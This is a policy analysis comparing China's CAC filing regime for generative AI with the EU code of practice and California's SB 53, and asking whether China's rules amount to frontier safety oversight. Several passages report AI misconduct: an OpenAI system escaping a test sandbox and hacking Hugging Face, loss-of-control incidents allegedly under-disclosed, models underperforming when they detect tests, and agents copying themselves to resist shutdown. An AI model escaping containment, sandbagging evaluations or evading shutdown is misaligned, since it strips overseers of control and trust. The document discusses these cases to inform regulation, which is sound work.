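# Whether China's algorithm filing and generative AI rules amount to frontier safety oversight

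## China's AI rules and the question of comparability

China regulates AI mainly through its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Before opening a chatbot or image generator to the Chinese public, a company must assess it against official criteria and file it with the CAC. The procedure grew out of rules on online content, starting with a registry of algorithms in 2022, and its main purpose is still to control the content these services give users. Foreign governments may have to judge whether it also protects against disasters that the most capable models might cause.

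Governments would have to judge whether other countries' AI rules are comparable to their own if they admitted AI to their markets only when its makers had worked under adequate safety rules. *International Governance of Civilian AI*, a proposal for extending standards, licensing and liability to the global level, describes one such arrangement. States would set up an International AI Organization to certify countries, rather than firms or individual AI projects, for compliance with international oversight standards. They could then enforce certification by banning imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. Nobody has founded such an organisation, but a single government could write a similar condition into its own law. It would then have to decide, country by country, whether foreign rules protect well enough to substitute for its own.

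Comparability is judged for a country as a whole, so it depends on what the state requires of every developer and what it can do to one that refuses, not on the good practices of one laboratory. A careful developer under weak rules would therefore be shut out along with careless ones.

Sheehan and Singer (2025) point out in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that Chinese developers have spread open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, well beyond China. A government that wrongly accepted the Chinese regime would therefore let in whatever the regime had failed to catch, while wrongly rejecting it would cut the government's own firms off from models they may already build on.

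### What kind of harm is at issue

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was one in mid-2026, when the US government used export rules to bar foreign nationals from accessing it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* mentions this episode. The category changes as the technology advances. Whether it includes a model some months behind the leaders depends on how broadly one reads "near", and this remains an open question for Chinese models.

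*Catastrophic risk* means the risk of mass casualties or comparable damage. One example is an extremist group learning from a model how to make a biological weapon. Chinese experts listed this case among the dangers of AI in the second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding document from September 2025.

*Loss of control* means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. For example, a software agent might copy itself to outside computers and keep working after its operators have tried to shut it down. The same framework proposes "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations of this sort.

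*Content control* covers rules on what a service may say, including political speech. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) cites sample test questions for Chinese models that class Taiwan's democratisation as "undermining national unity". When the researchers asked a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI about this democratisation, the model denied that any such process existed. That answer may satisfy a censor, but it doesn't show whether the model could help someone attack a power grid.

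### The institutions

The CAC has authority over online information, algorithms and data, and it runs the filing system. It is as much a Communist Party body as a state one. A Party commission sits above it, according to Asia Society, and Zhuang Rongwen, who has led the CAC since 2018, is also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department. China Media Project places the CAC directly under that department. Asia Society describes the formal structure more exactly, but the difference matters little here because on either account the people who clear AI services for release are also responsible for managing public opinion.

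TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, writes the technical standards and safety frameworks for AI. Sheehan and Singer describe it as an organisation under the CAC, so the same hierarchy both writes the tests and judges the results.

Three ministries have narrower roles. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology makes industrial policy and oversees technical standards for the sector. In August 2026 it put the number of key AI standards at nearly 200, according to Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026). The Ministry of Science and Technology funds research and shapes innovation policy, and the Ministry of Public Security polices cybercrime and network security. The National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy, has lately gained influence over AI policy, including the preparation of a general AI law.

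Asia Society concludes that none of them both specialises in evaluating the risks of frontier models and has authority across the fields those risks touch. It finds a similar gap between expertise and authority in Washington. *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) includes a telling anecdote about the CAC's own competence. At one meeting in the registry's early days, staff of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to the regulator's officials. The officials have had several years of practice since then.

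### From news feeds to generative AI

China's first binding AI rules covered recommendation algorithms, the software that picks what a user of a news or shopping app sees next, and did not use the term "artificial intelligence". They arose from a political worry that began with Toutiao, according to *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024). Toutiao was a news app whose algorithmic feed threatened the Party's ability to choose which stories reached readers. The CAC and three other agencies signed the rules on 31 December 2021, and they took effect on 1 March 2022. Providers had to "actively transmit positive energy" and keep a way to intervene manually in lists of trending topics. Before the rules were final, a magazine exposé of how delivery algorithms endangered couriers caused an outcry, and the rules also protect the pay and rest of workers whose schedules an algorithm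 sets. Users gained the right to switch recommendations off.

The registry was the part that lasted. Providers whose algorithms could sway public opinion or mobilise people had to submit basic information and a security self-assessment. The CAC published the first thirty entries in August 2022, including algorithms from Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance.

Rules on "deep synthesis" came next and took effect on 10 January 2023. The term covers the use of deep learning to generate or alter text, images, audio and video. Sheehan reports that Chinese technology companies had nudged regulators towards the term because "deepfakes" sounded more ominous. The rules required watermarks on synthetic content, forbade fake news, and extended the registry to organisations that supply the underlying technology. The agencies signed the rules on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

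The CAC and six other bodies responded to the wave of chatbots that followed with the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023. Today's filing procedure for generative AI is based on these rules. Labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025 and require both visible labels and hidden markers on AI-generated content. The legislature then amended the Cybersecurity Law, with effect from 1 January 2026. CGTN's *Draft law amendment highlights AI safety, development* (2025) presented the draft as adding provisions on the safe and sound development of AI. The broadly worded provisions require the state to support research, improve ethical norms and strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision, but leave the duties of developers to other texts.

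China still has no general AI law. The State Council, the country's cabinet, listed a draft among its preparatory items in 2023 and 2024 but dropped it from the 2025 plan, as the legal scholar Zhang Linghan noted in a commentary quoted in Geopolitechs' *China's AI law recent developments*. In March 2026, however, the head of the legislature's Standing Committee spoke of stepping up research on AI legislation, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research* (2026). By May, the State Council's agenda included accelerating a comprehensive law, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026).

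An official of the National Development and Reform Commission repeated the promise on 3 November. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* ("China will speed up basic and comprehensive AI legislation", 2026) reported it the next day and stated that the country did not yet have a unified national AI statute. Two days later the Standing Committee closed its session. It had adopted laws on cross-border corruption, public-interest litigation and Antarctica, and had ratified the agreement establishing a World AI Cooperation Organization, but the list of new laws in Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) includes none on AI. A foreign government judging China's rules at the end of 2026 therefore has to work from the existing patchwork and can give little weight to a promised law whose contents nobody has published.

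### Which texts bind

The patchwork consists of documents of very different legal weight, and English-language accounts often call all of them "regulations".

| Rank | Who issues it | Example | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | The National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Cybersecurity Law | Yes |
| Departmental rule | The CAC and ministries, often jointly | Interim Measures; labelling rules | Yes, but it must yield to laws and to State Council regulations |
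| Mandatory standard (code GB) | National standards authorities | Technical standard for labelling AI content, GB 45438-2025 | Yes |
| Recommended standard (code GB/T) | National standards authorities | Basic requirements for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025 | Not by itself |
| Framework | TC260 | AI Safety Governance Framework | No |

Almost all the rules specific to AI sit below the top row. Chambers' *The Evolution and Imperatives of Artificial Intelligence Governance in China* likewise treats the laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information as the pillars and the AI rules as targeted additions. Where no higher law applies, Chinese law on administrative penalties lets a departmental rule create only warnings, public criticism and fines up to a ceiling set by the State Council. These penalties are small for a company that trains frontier models, so deterrence depends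 a good deal on whether a rule can draw on heavier penalties in a higher law. In China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), the Chinese legal scholars Zhi Zhenfeng and Dai Xin recommend moving the provisions on algorithm registration and security assessment into higher-level legislation, "when appropriate", to strengthen their authority and enforceability. They also defend China's approach of issuing targeted rules first and a comprehensive law once conditions allow, arguing that risks differ too much between industries for one general statute to fit them all.

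The GB/T standards in the lower rows of the table are formally voluntary (the "T" stands for *tuijian*, "recommended"). But the CAC expects a provider to meet the basic requirements standard before it clears a generative AI service, so a company that wants to reach the Chinese public has little choice. The standard's predecessor, TC260-003 of 2024, worked in much the same way, although it was only a technical document of the committee. An assessment that counted only formally binding texts would omit the most detailed part of the regime.

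Treating a framework as if it were already a rule would be the opposite mistake. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn its framework into binding standards and regulatory tools much faster than the United States would with comparable guidance. Some evidence supports them. TC260 published a draft plan of the necessary standards four months after the framework's first version appeared, and several labelling standards had taken effect within a year. But labelling is about the easiest item on the list. When China issued its first national standards on AI security in 2025, the newsletter AI Safety in China observed that they covered current harms but not emerging frontier risks.

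### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security". Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) explains that in English, safety is about preventing harm in general, while security often implies an adversary. Translators from Chinese have to choose between the two, and their choice affects how the text reads. The English version of the first framework, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, has "AI safety risks" in its opening paragraph and "equal emphasis on development and security" in its first principle, but the Chinese uses *anquan* in both places. The ambiguity can also obscure what companies must file. When Sheehan and Du studied the algorithm registry's user manual in 2022, they found that companies had to upload an "Algorithm Security Self-Assessment", but could not tell from the label whether it concerned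 public expression, the misuse of generative models, attacks on the algorithm, or some mixture.

Translating *anquan* as "safety" can make a Chinese text sound more concerned with catastrophe than it is. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed a pledge on AI *anquan*. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a US research institute, saw a surprising consensus with Western developers on guarding against catastrophic risks. China Media Project objects that ten of the signatories had also contributed to the basic requirements standard, which puts violations of "core socialist values" first in a list of 31 risks. It infers that the companies probably used *anquan* in the same sense in the pledge. The overlap is suggestive but does not settle what the companies meant, since a company can help draft a censorship test for its regulator and still worry about losing control of its models.

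In the framework's second version, *anquan* extends to nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and to systems that escape human control. "Security" can therefore mislead in the opposite way, if readers take it to mean only the security of the Party's rule. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology whose commentary Sheehan and Singer quote, considers the attention to these extreme risks one of the second version's most important changes.

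## Setting the yardstick for frontier safety oversight

Translating *anquan* as "safety" or "security" doesn't settle whether China's rules guard against catastrophe. Judging that requires a list of what a safety regime has to do, whatever terms it uses. Two texts written for frontier risk are detailed enough to supply one: the safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and the California law SB 53.

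### The European code of practice

The code spells out duties that the EU's AI Act imposes in a few lines. Article 55 covers providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Models usually fall into this category because of the amount of computation used to train them. Wikipedia's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* puts the threshold at more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps.

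The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires every company that signs it to examine four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and manipulation of large populations or high-level decision-makers. For each risk, the company defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached, and describes the safeguards it would need at each tier. It then tests the model, estimates the risk, adds a safety margin and decides whether the result is acceptable. If it isn't, the company must reduce the risk before it continues developing, releasing or using the model.

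The company makes this decision itself. It must send a full report to the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for the Act, by the time the model reaches the market, though the Office can allow up to fifteen more working days. No official has to approve the model first. China's procedure is stricter in form on this point, because the CAC clears a service before the public can use it.

Providers must comply with the Act, but signing the code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories can show compliance by following the code, while other providers have to show it by other means. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba is listed as a signatory.

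The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. The Chinese business journalist 高 (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* ("EU AI regulation enters the phase of real enforcement") that the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model and require access to it, order corrective measures up to withdrawal from the market, and impose fines. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

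The Commission has started gently. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes formal questionnaires that the AI Office sent on 24 August, with extra questions on Article 55 for providers of systemic-risk models. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the enforcement powers took effect. Models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

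### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. That is ten times the European threshold. Most of its duties fall only on developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

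The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft. Information that is already public elsewhere in similar form does not count.

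A large developer must publish and follow a framework describing how it sets danger thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and secures unreleased model weights. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. Employees who work on these risks have legal protection if they report serious dangers or violations.

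SB 53 sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be. It holds each company to its own safety framework, so a company with a strict framework can break the law by doing something a lax framework would allow. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accuses OpenAI of such a violation. The group says OpenAI did not publish risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including for loss of control. Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty of at most $1 million per violation, and the law gives no one the power to stop a model.

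### Eight functions

The two texts differ in strictness, but between them they cover eight functions.

| Function | EU code and AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations; extends to development and the developer's own use | Above 10²⁶ operations; extends to internal use |
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | State-of-the-art tests for four named risks, before release and afterwards | Assessment of catastrophic risk under the company's own framework |
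| Safeguards tied to thresholds | Company sets tiers and may proceed only if the risk is acceptable | Company sets thresholds and must follow its framework |
| Protection of model weights | Defences against a specified class of attacker | Framework must cover unreleased weights |
| Incident reporting | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
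| Outside scrutiny | Independent evaluators, with exceptions; full report to the AI Office | Published summaries; protection for whistleblowers |
| Power to halt | Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | None |
| Penalties | Up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million | Up to $1 million per violation |

Coverage comes first because a model outside the rules is exempt from every other requirement. Computation is a rough measure of capability, since developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with the same amount. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks, and it ordered a yearly review of the definitions. A regime that identified dangerous models another way, such as by testing them, would serve the same purpose, perhaps better.

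Frontier safety oversight also has to cover models that the public cannot use yet. In July 2026, an OpenAI system escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software vulnerability, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). A rule that applies only once a service opens to the public would have come too late.

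Evaluations reveal little if the testers don't try hard. The European code requires testers to match the skill of likely attackers and to guard against a model that underperforms on purpose when it detects a test. It treats twenty working days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations. Checking that a chatbot refuses to answer a list of forbidden questions is far easier, but a model can refuse them all and still have the dangerous capability.

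The code is unusually specific about the attackers that companies must protect model weights from. Companies must at least plan for insiders and for a group of about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The duty ends when the developer publishes the weights, and it does not apply if a more capable model is already free to download. For Chinese developers that publish their models, weight security therefore matters mainly before release. Nobody can recall the copies afterwards, so most of the scrutiny has to fall on the decision to publish.

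The yardstick includes outside scrutiny because a company's own disclosures can be incomplete. California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegation.

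Both texts cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but only the European code also covers manipulation. A yardstick for catastrophic risk can use the three harms they share. Of the harms on the European list, manipulation is the closest to China's concern with public opinion, and including it would raise the separate problem of distinguishing protection from censorship.

A high score on one function can't make up for a zero on another. Heavy fines are useless for frontier safety if they punish only forbidden speech, and the power to halt a model does little if nobody has tested the model and found a reason to halt it.

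### Same rules, same functions or same results

A government can compare a foreign regime with its own by looking for the same rules, different rules that perform the same functions, or the same results.

Requiring the same rules is a simple test, but it is too strict. Europe and California would fail each other's test on the computation threshold alone. Such a requirement can also cause problems under trade law. When the United States banned shrimp from countries that did not protect sea turtles from fishing nets, the World Trade Organization's appeals body objected in 1998 that it was in effect requiring other countries to copy its programme. In 2001 the appeals body accepted a revised version that allowed programmes "comparable in effectiveness".

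European data protection law uses a test that falls between functions and results. Personal data can flow freely from the EU to a country that the Commission has found to provide "adequate" protection. In 2015, in a case brought by the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems, the EU's Court of Justice held that this meant protection "essentially equivalent" to Europe's own. The foreign country could use different means, but they had to work in practice, and the Commission had to check periodically that they still did. The court struck down the existing arrangement with the United States in that case and its successor in 2020, although the United States had given written assurances both times. It rejected the successor because American surveillance went beyond what was strictly necessary and Europeans had no effective remedy against it.

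American regulation of derivatives offers a more piecemeal model. Under a policy called *substituted compliance*, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) lets some foreign swap dealers follow their home country's rules instead of the American ones. Following its 2013 guidance, the CFTC compared the two sets of rules by category, such as risk management or record-keeping, and considered their objectives and the foreign regulator's ability to supervise and enforce. The rules did not have to be identical. Later that year it accepted many categories of rules from six jurisdictions, including the EU and Japan, but dealers still had to follow the American rules where it found gaps.

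SB 53 contains a limited version of the same mechanism. California's Office of Emergency Services may accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's if its standards are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" those of SB 53. The federal rule must also be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A developer that opts for the federal rule and then breaks it has violated California's law. The intent condition matters for China, where a requirement may look like a safety test but serve mainly to control content.

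Catastrophes are too rare for us to compare oversight regimes by their outcomes, though that would be the best yardstick. Suppose one country's regime leaves a 2% chance of catastrophe each year and another's leaves 1%. The first would get through five years without a catastrophe about 90% of the time, and the second about 95% of the time, so five years without one would be almost no evidence of which regime was safer. Test results could be used instead, but they have become less trustworthy. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected.

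That leaves functions as the best standard for AI. This standard lets China use its own institutions and methods, and a foreign government can check whether China meets it by looking at laws and enforcement records. But a function can exist on paper and achieve nothing, so the comparison also needs to measure how far each function is carried out in practice.

### Grading the evidence

Four grades can provide that measure:

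- *Written* means that a public text from a state body describes the function and applies it to catastrophic harm.
- *Binding* means that a developer who ignores it faces a legal consequence, either under that text or under a law behind it.
- *Applied* means that there is a record of its use on an actual model at or near the frontier.
- *Effective* means that there is evidence of reduced danger, for example a release that a developer delayed or a weakness that it repaired because of the rule.

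The second grade depends on what happens to a company that declines to follow a code or standard. The European code is voluntary but backed by the AI Act, so it would be unfair to dismiss a Chinese standard merely because it is formally voluntary. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), however, excludes voluntary industry commitments because whoever issues them has no mandate to govern. By that test, the pledge that seventeen Chinese companies signed in 2024 earns no grade, and neither do American companies' safety policies unless a law such as SB 53 holds the companies to them.

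The same study leaves out defence and national security, where governments often don't publish their rules, so an outsider cannot tell a secret rule from one that doesn't exist. Anyone assessing such cases needs the answer "not shown" as well as "yes", "partly" and "no". "Not shown" does not count towards acceptance, since a government can hardly rely on protection it cannot see, but China can still supply the evidence.

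The Hugging Face hack shows why the grades have to be separate. California had a written and binding duty to report incidents at the time, but Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the case. The law's definitions suggest why. Loss of control and theft of model weights count as reportable incidents only if they cause death or bodily injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk counts only if it reaches the law's very high threshold. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count without casualties, but only if its behaviour shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had originally opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it a month after disclosing the hack.

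The European code looks better suited to such a case, since it sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches and expressly includes cyberattacks. But 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the hack from a company blog post. In July the Commission could not yet enforce the Act's duties on general-purpose models, so the episode reflects the grace period more than the rule itself.

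California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the hack in November. Xinhua reports that the suit alleges unfair competition and public nuisance, areas of law much older and broader than SB 53. He is seeking court orders to change the company's practices, along with penalties of $2,500 per violation. SB 53 includes no power to halt, but if he wins, general law will have supplied something close to it. A fair comparison therefore has to cover general laws as well as AI rules, in both China and California.

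A judge would fill in the following table for each country.

| Function | What to look for | Written | Binding | Applied | Effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Rules that reach the most capable models, including those in internal use | | | | |
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | Serious tests for weapons, cyberattack and loss of control | | | | |
| Safeguards tied to thresholds | Stronger protection as capability rises, fixed in advance | | | | |
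| Protection of model weights | Defences against theft by outsiders, by insiders or by the model itself | | | | |
| Incident reporting | Prompt reports to an authority, including near misses | | | | |
| Outside scrutiny | Evaluators or officials who do not depend on the developer | | | | |
| Power to halt | Authority to stop development, release or use because of catastrophic risk | | | | |
| Penalties | Costs large enough to matter to a frontier developer | | | | |

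The last column will be hard to fill for any country. Bengio and colleagues observe that most risk management is still voluntary and that only a few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of it into law, so there is little experience to study. A standard that required proof of effectiveness in every row would exclude every country. A more realistic standard would require functions to be binding and applied, and would count evidence of effectiveness in a country's favour and evidence of failure against it.

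### Certifying whole countries

Filling in the table for dozens of countries would be a lot of work for one government. *International Governance of Civilian AI*, by Robert Trager and colleagues (2023), would give the task to the international certifying body described earlier. The proposal draws on the organisations that oversee standards in civil aviation and shipping, and on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which assesses countries' defences against money laundering. FATF's method resembles the grades above, in that its assessors mark each country separately on whether the necessary laws exist and whether the system works.

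Under the scheme, which covers only civilian AI, an international body would examine national regulators, and the regulators would continue to deal with their own companies. Trager and colleagues contrast this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit nuclear sites. They expect governments with leading AI companies to accept the lighter arrangement more readily because it exposes fewer industrial secrets. Countries without the necessary staff could ask the body to monitor companies for them.

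To back up the import ban, members could stop exporting specialised chips to uncertified countries. After a transition period, a country might have to write these restrictions into its own law to keep its certificate. Enforcement usually fails because each state leaves it to others, but here a state that wanted to avoid enforcing the rules would need others to refuse too.

The proposal depends on agreed minimum standards, and China and the United States would both have to accept them for the scheme to cover the leading developers. Trager and colleagues suggest starting with a smaller group if necessary and guarding against political use of certification. That danger is serious for any judgement about China, because governments competing with China in AI would have a motive to fail it.

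A single certificate would also force a government to accept or reject China's rules as a whole. The CFTC's category-by-category approach would let it accept some Chinese requirements and add its own where it found gaps. This could work for evaluation, because the importing country can test a model itself before admitting it. It would not work for weight security or internal use, because a foreign government cannot supervise what happens inside a Chinese laboratory. It would have to rely on the Chinese state for those functions or go without oversight.

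### Is the yardstick Western?

A Chinese official could fairly object to being measured against these two texts, since China had no part in writing either. The objection has some merit for details such as $500 million of revenue or a fine of 3% of turnover, which are not universal and which a table of functions leaves out. It is weaker for the list of dangers, because China's own framework of September 2025 also names weapons and loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report* examines the same dangers, and its expert panel includes a Chinese nominee. This is limited support, because the panel gave only technical feedback and endorsed no policy.

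The objection is harder to answer when the United States is the judge, because it has no binding federal law on frontier models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that California, New York and Illinois have enacted such laws, which focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. If comparability meant only "no worse than our own national rules", the United States would have almost nothing to compare China's regime with, and a very weak regime could pass.

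The same table should apply to every country, including the one doing the judging. State laws would earn the United States some credit, and so might general powers, such as the export rules that Washington applied to Fable 5, but other rows might stay empty. An empty American row would not make the same gap in China's rules any safer, but it would weaken Washington's case for excluding Chinese models on that ground while admitting American ones. World trade rules similarly allow import restrictions that protect life and health only if the restrictions do not discriminate arbitrarily between countries in the same position.

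## Who must file and how a filing is decided

A company must file in China if it offers the mainland public a generative AI service that could influence opinion or stir people to act, regardless of how powerful the underlying model is. Europe and California instead determine which models their rules cover by the amount of computation used in training.

### What triggers a filing

Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires providers of generative AI services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" (具有舆论属性或者社会动员能力) to carry out a security assessment and file with the CAC. The phrase comes from the regulation of social media. The CAC defined it in 2018, in rules that appear in English in DigiChina's *New Rules Target Public Opinion and Mobilization Online in China* (2018). The definition covers forums, microblogs, chat rooms, short videos and live streaming,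 among others, and any other online service that gives the public a channel for opinions or could incite people "to engage in specific activities".

A chatbot fits this definition awkwardly because it talks to one person at a time, but officials still put chatbots through filing. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* reports that the procedure generally applies to every generative AI product open to the public, whether people reach it through a chat window or an API, which lets other software call the model. The article draws on interviews that Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, conducted between April and June 2024 with several Chinese lawyers who had direct experience of filings. If the lawyers are right, the phrase about public opinion excludes very little, and whether a product must be filed depends mainly on Article 2.

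Article 2 limits the Interim Measures to services that generate text, images, audio, video or similar content for the public in mainland China. The Measures don't cover companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public, so these organizations don't have to file and aren't subject to the provisions on training data and official inspections.

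The CAC narrowed the scope on purpose. Its April 2023 draft covered anyone "developing or using" generative AI products to serve the public, according to a comparison of the draft and final texts by the Chinese law firm Han Kun (2023). The final version dropped "developing" and added the exclusion. Han Kun credited public comments for the change. The firm wrote in *平衡与发展* ("Balance and development", 2023) that the exclusion greatly lightened the burden on model development and reassured companies that wanted to use generative AI in their own offices. The draft would have given the CAC a better argument for examining development inside AI laboratories, though it was hardly a frontier safety law, since it too tied development to serving the public.

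Neither Article 2 nor Article 17 mentions training computation or dangerous capabilities, and small models aren't exempt. The law firm Merits & Tree lists seven services that run on mobile phones among the filings announced in July 2026, in its *人工智能月刊* ("AI Monthly", 2026). A model small enough to run on a phone therefore goes through the same procedure as the largest public chatbot, while a much larger model kept inside a laboratory doesn't go through the procedure at all.

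When Chinese regulators do set a numerical threshold, they base it on the number of users. In April 2026, the CAC and four other agencies issued rules for AI companions, which took effect in July. A University of Cologne blog calls them the first dedicated national regulation of such services. A provider must assess its service at launch, after major technical changes, and when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, according to Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* ("A panorama of China's AI regulations", 2026). The number of users is a sensible measure for emotional dependence but a poor one for help with a biological weapon, because a single user may be enough to cause the harm.

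The 2018 rules require providers to assess their measures against "the risk of losing control over social mobilization", meaning the risk that a crowd gets out of control. This is the one phrase in the rules that sounds like frontier safety.

### Four cases

A company that opens a chatbot to anyone in mainland China needs a generative AI filing. So does a company that sells public access to its model through an API, because Article 22 counts this as providing a service. The requirement is less certain for products sold only to businesses, but industry insiders told Bit Wise that officials read "public-facing" fairly broadly and may include some of them. The rules also apply to foreign chatbots run on servers abroad, since Article 20 lets the CAC have other bodies block a service that breaks Chinese rules.

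A travel agency that builds an assistant on a model someone else has already filed, for example, needs only to register the app with the local branch of the CAC, provided the assistant sends each question directly to that model. The model's maker has already gone through the assessment, so repeating it for every app would waste effort. Building on another company's model doesn't always qualify for this lighter path. *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025), from the Beijing Municipal Government, reports that Mercedes-Benz based its Chinese in-car assistant on a model from ByteDance's Douyin and still went through the national filing. Perhaps Mercedes had altered the model enough for officials to treat it as a new one.

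This division makes sense for regulating content, because an app that passes on a filed model's answers will mostly produce the same content as the model. It makes less sense for catastrophic risk, because an app can connect the model to tools that the model's own chat window lacks, such as software that scans networks for weaknesses or controls laboratory equipment. The combination may be much more dangerous than the chatbot alone, yet the app goes through the easier procedure.

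The third case, which matters most for frontier safety, is a developer that trains a model stronger than anything it has released and lets only its own staff and software agents use it. Under Article 2, it has nothing to file. A Chinese developer running the test that led to the Hugging Face hack would not have had to file anything beforehand. General law still applies, including the criminal law on hacking, but it is mostly enforced after the damage is done.

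A newer set of rules, the trial measures on AI ethics, does cover research. The measures took effect in March 2026 and apply to universities, research institutes, health bodies and companies. As Han Kun describes them, an ethics committee inside the institution reviews projects and reports every year to a national platform. Outside experts must also review three kinds of high-risk work: systems merging humans and machines that strongly affect emotions or health, models able to steer public thinking, and highly autonomous decision systems for safety-sensitive settings. An in-house research agent might fall into the last group if somebody considered its setting safety-sensitive. A powerful general model doesn't obviously belong to any of the three, and the institution that built it is the first to decide whether it does.

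Some institutions also keep their own records. Peking University's registration form for in-house models (2026) covers whether a model is still in development or testing, who can use it (from the research team alone to the general public), and whether its base model has a CAC filing number. A regulator of internal models would need this sort of inventory, but one university's form is little evidence of what commercial laboratories do.

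In the fourth case, a developer uploads a model's weights to a foreign site and offers no service in China. The Interim Measures regulate the provision of a service that generates content, and a downloadable file does not naturally fit that description. Anyone who runs the downloaded model for the mainland public becomes a provider and has to file, unlike someone who runs it in Brazil. If the developer also has a chatbot in China, the chatbot needs a filing, but Articles 2 and 17 impose no separate check on the upload, which can't be reversed.

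Other laws may apply to the upload. Han Kun warned in June 2026 that giving model weights to a foreign party can count as exporting restricted technology, and the export registration introduced that October is a further procedure with its own purposes. Sheehan and Singer found that the non-binding framework of September 2025 contained the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the specific dangers of open weights. The only remedy it proposed was for developers to better assess how flaws spread from open models to the products built on them.

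The filing duty therefore applies to a frontier model only once its developer offers it to the mainland public. An assessor could count this as partial coverage of released models, but as no coverage of internal use or of publishing weights abroad.

### From application to listing

A company that must file starts with the CAC's branch in its province. Guangzhou's official guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引* ("Guide to algorithm filing, large-model filing and registration"), which was online by June 2025, gives the clearest description of the steps. The company reports to the provincial office and receives a filing form. It then assesses its own model, writes up the results and prepares accounts that officials can use to test the service.

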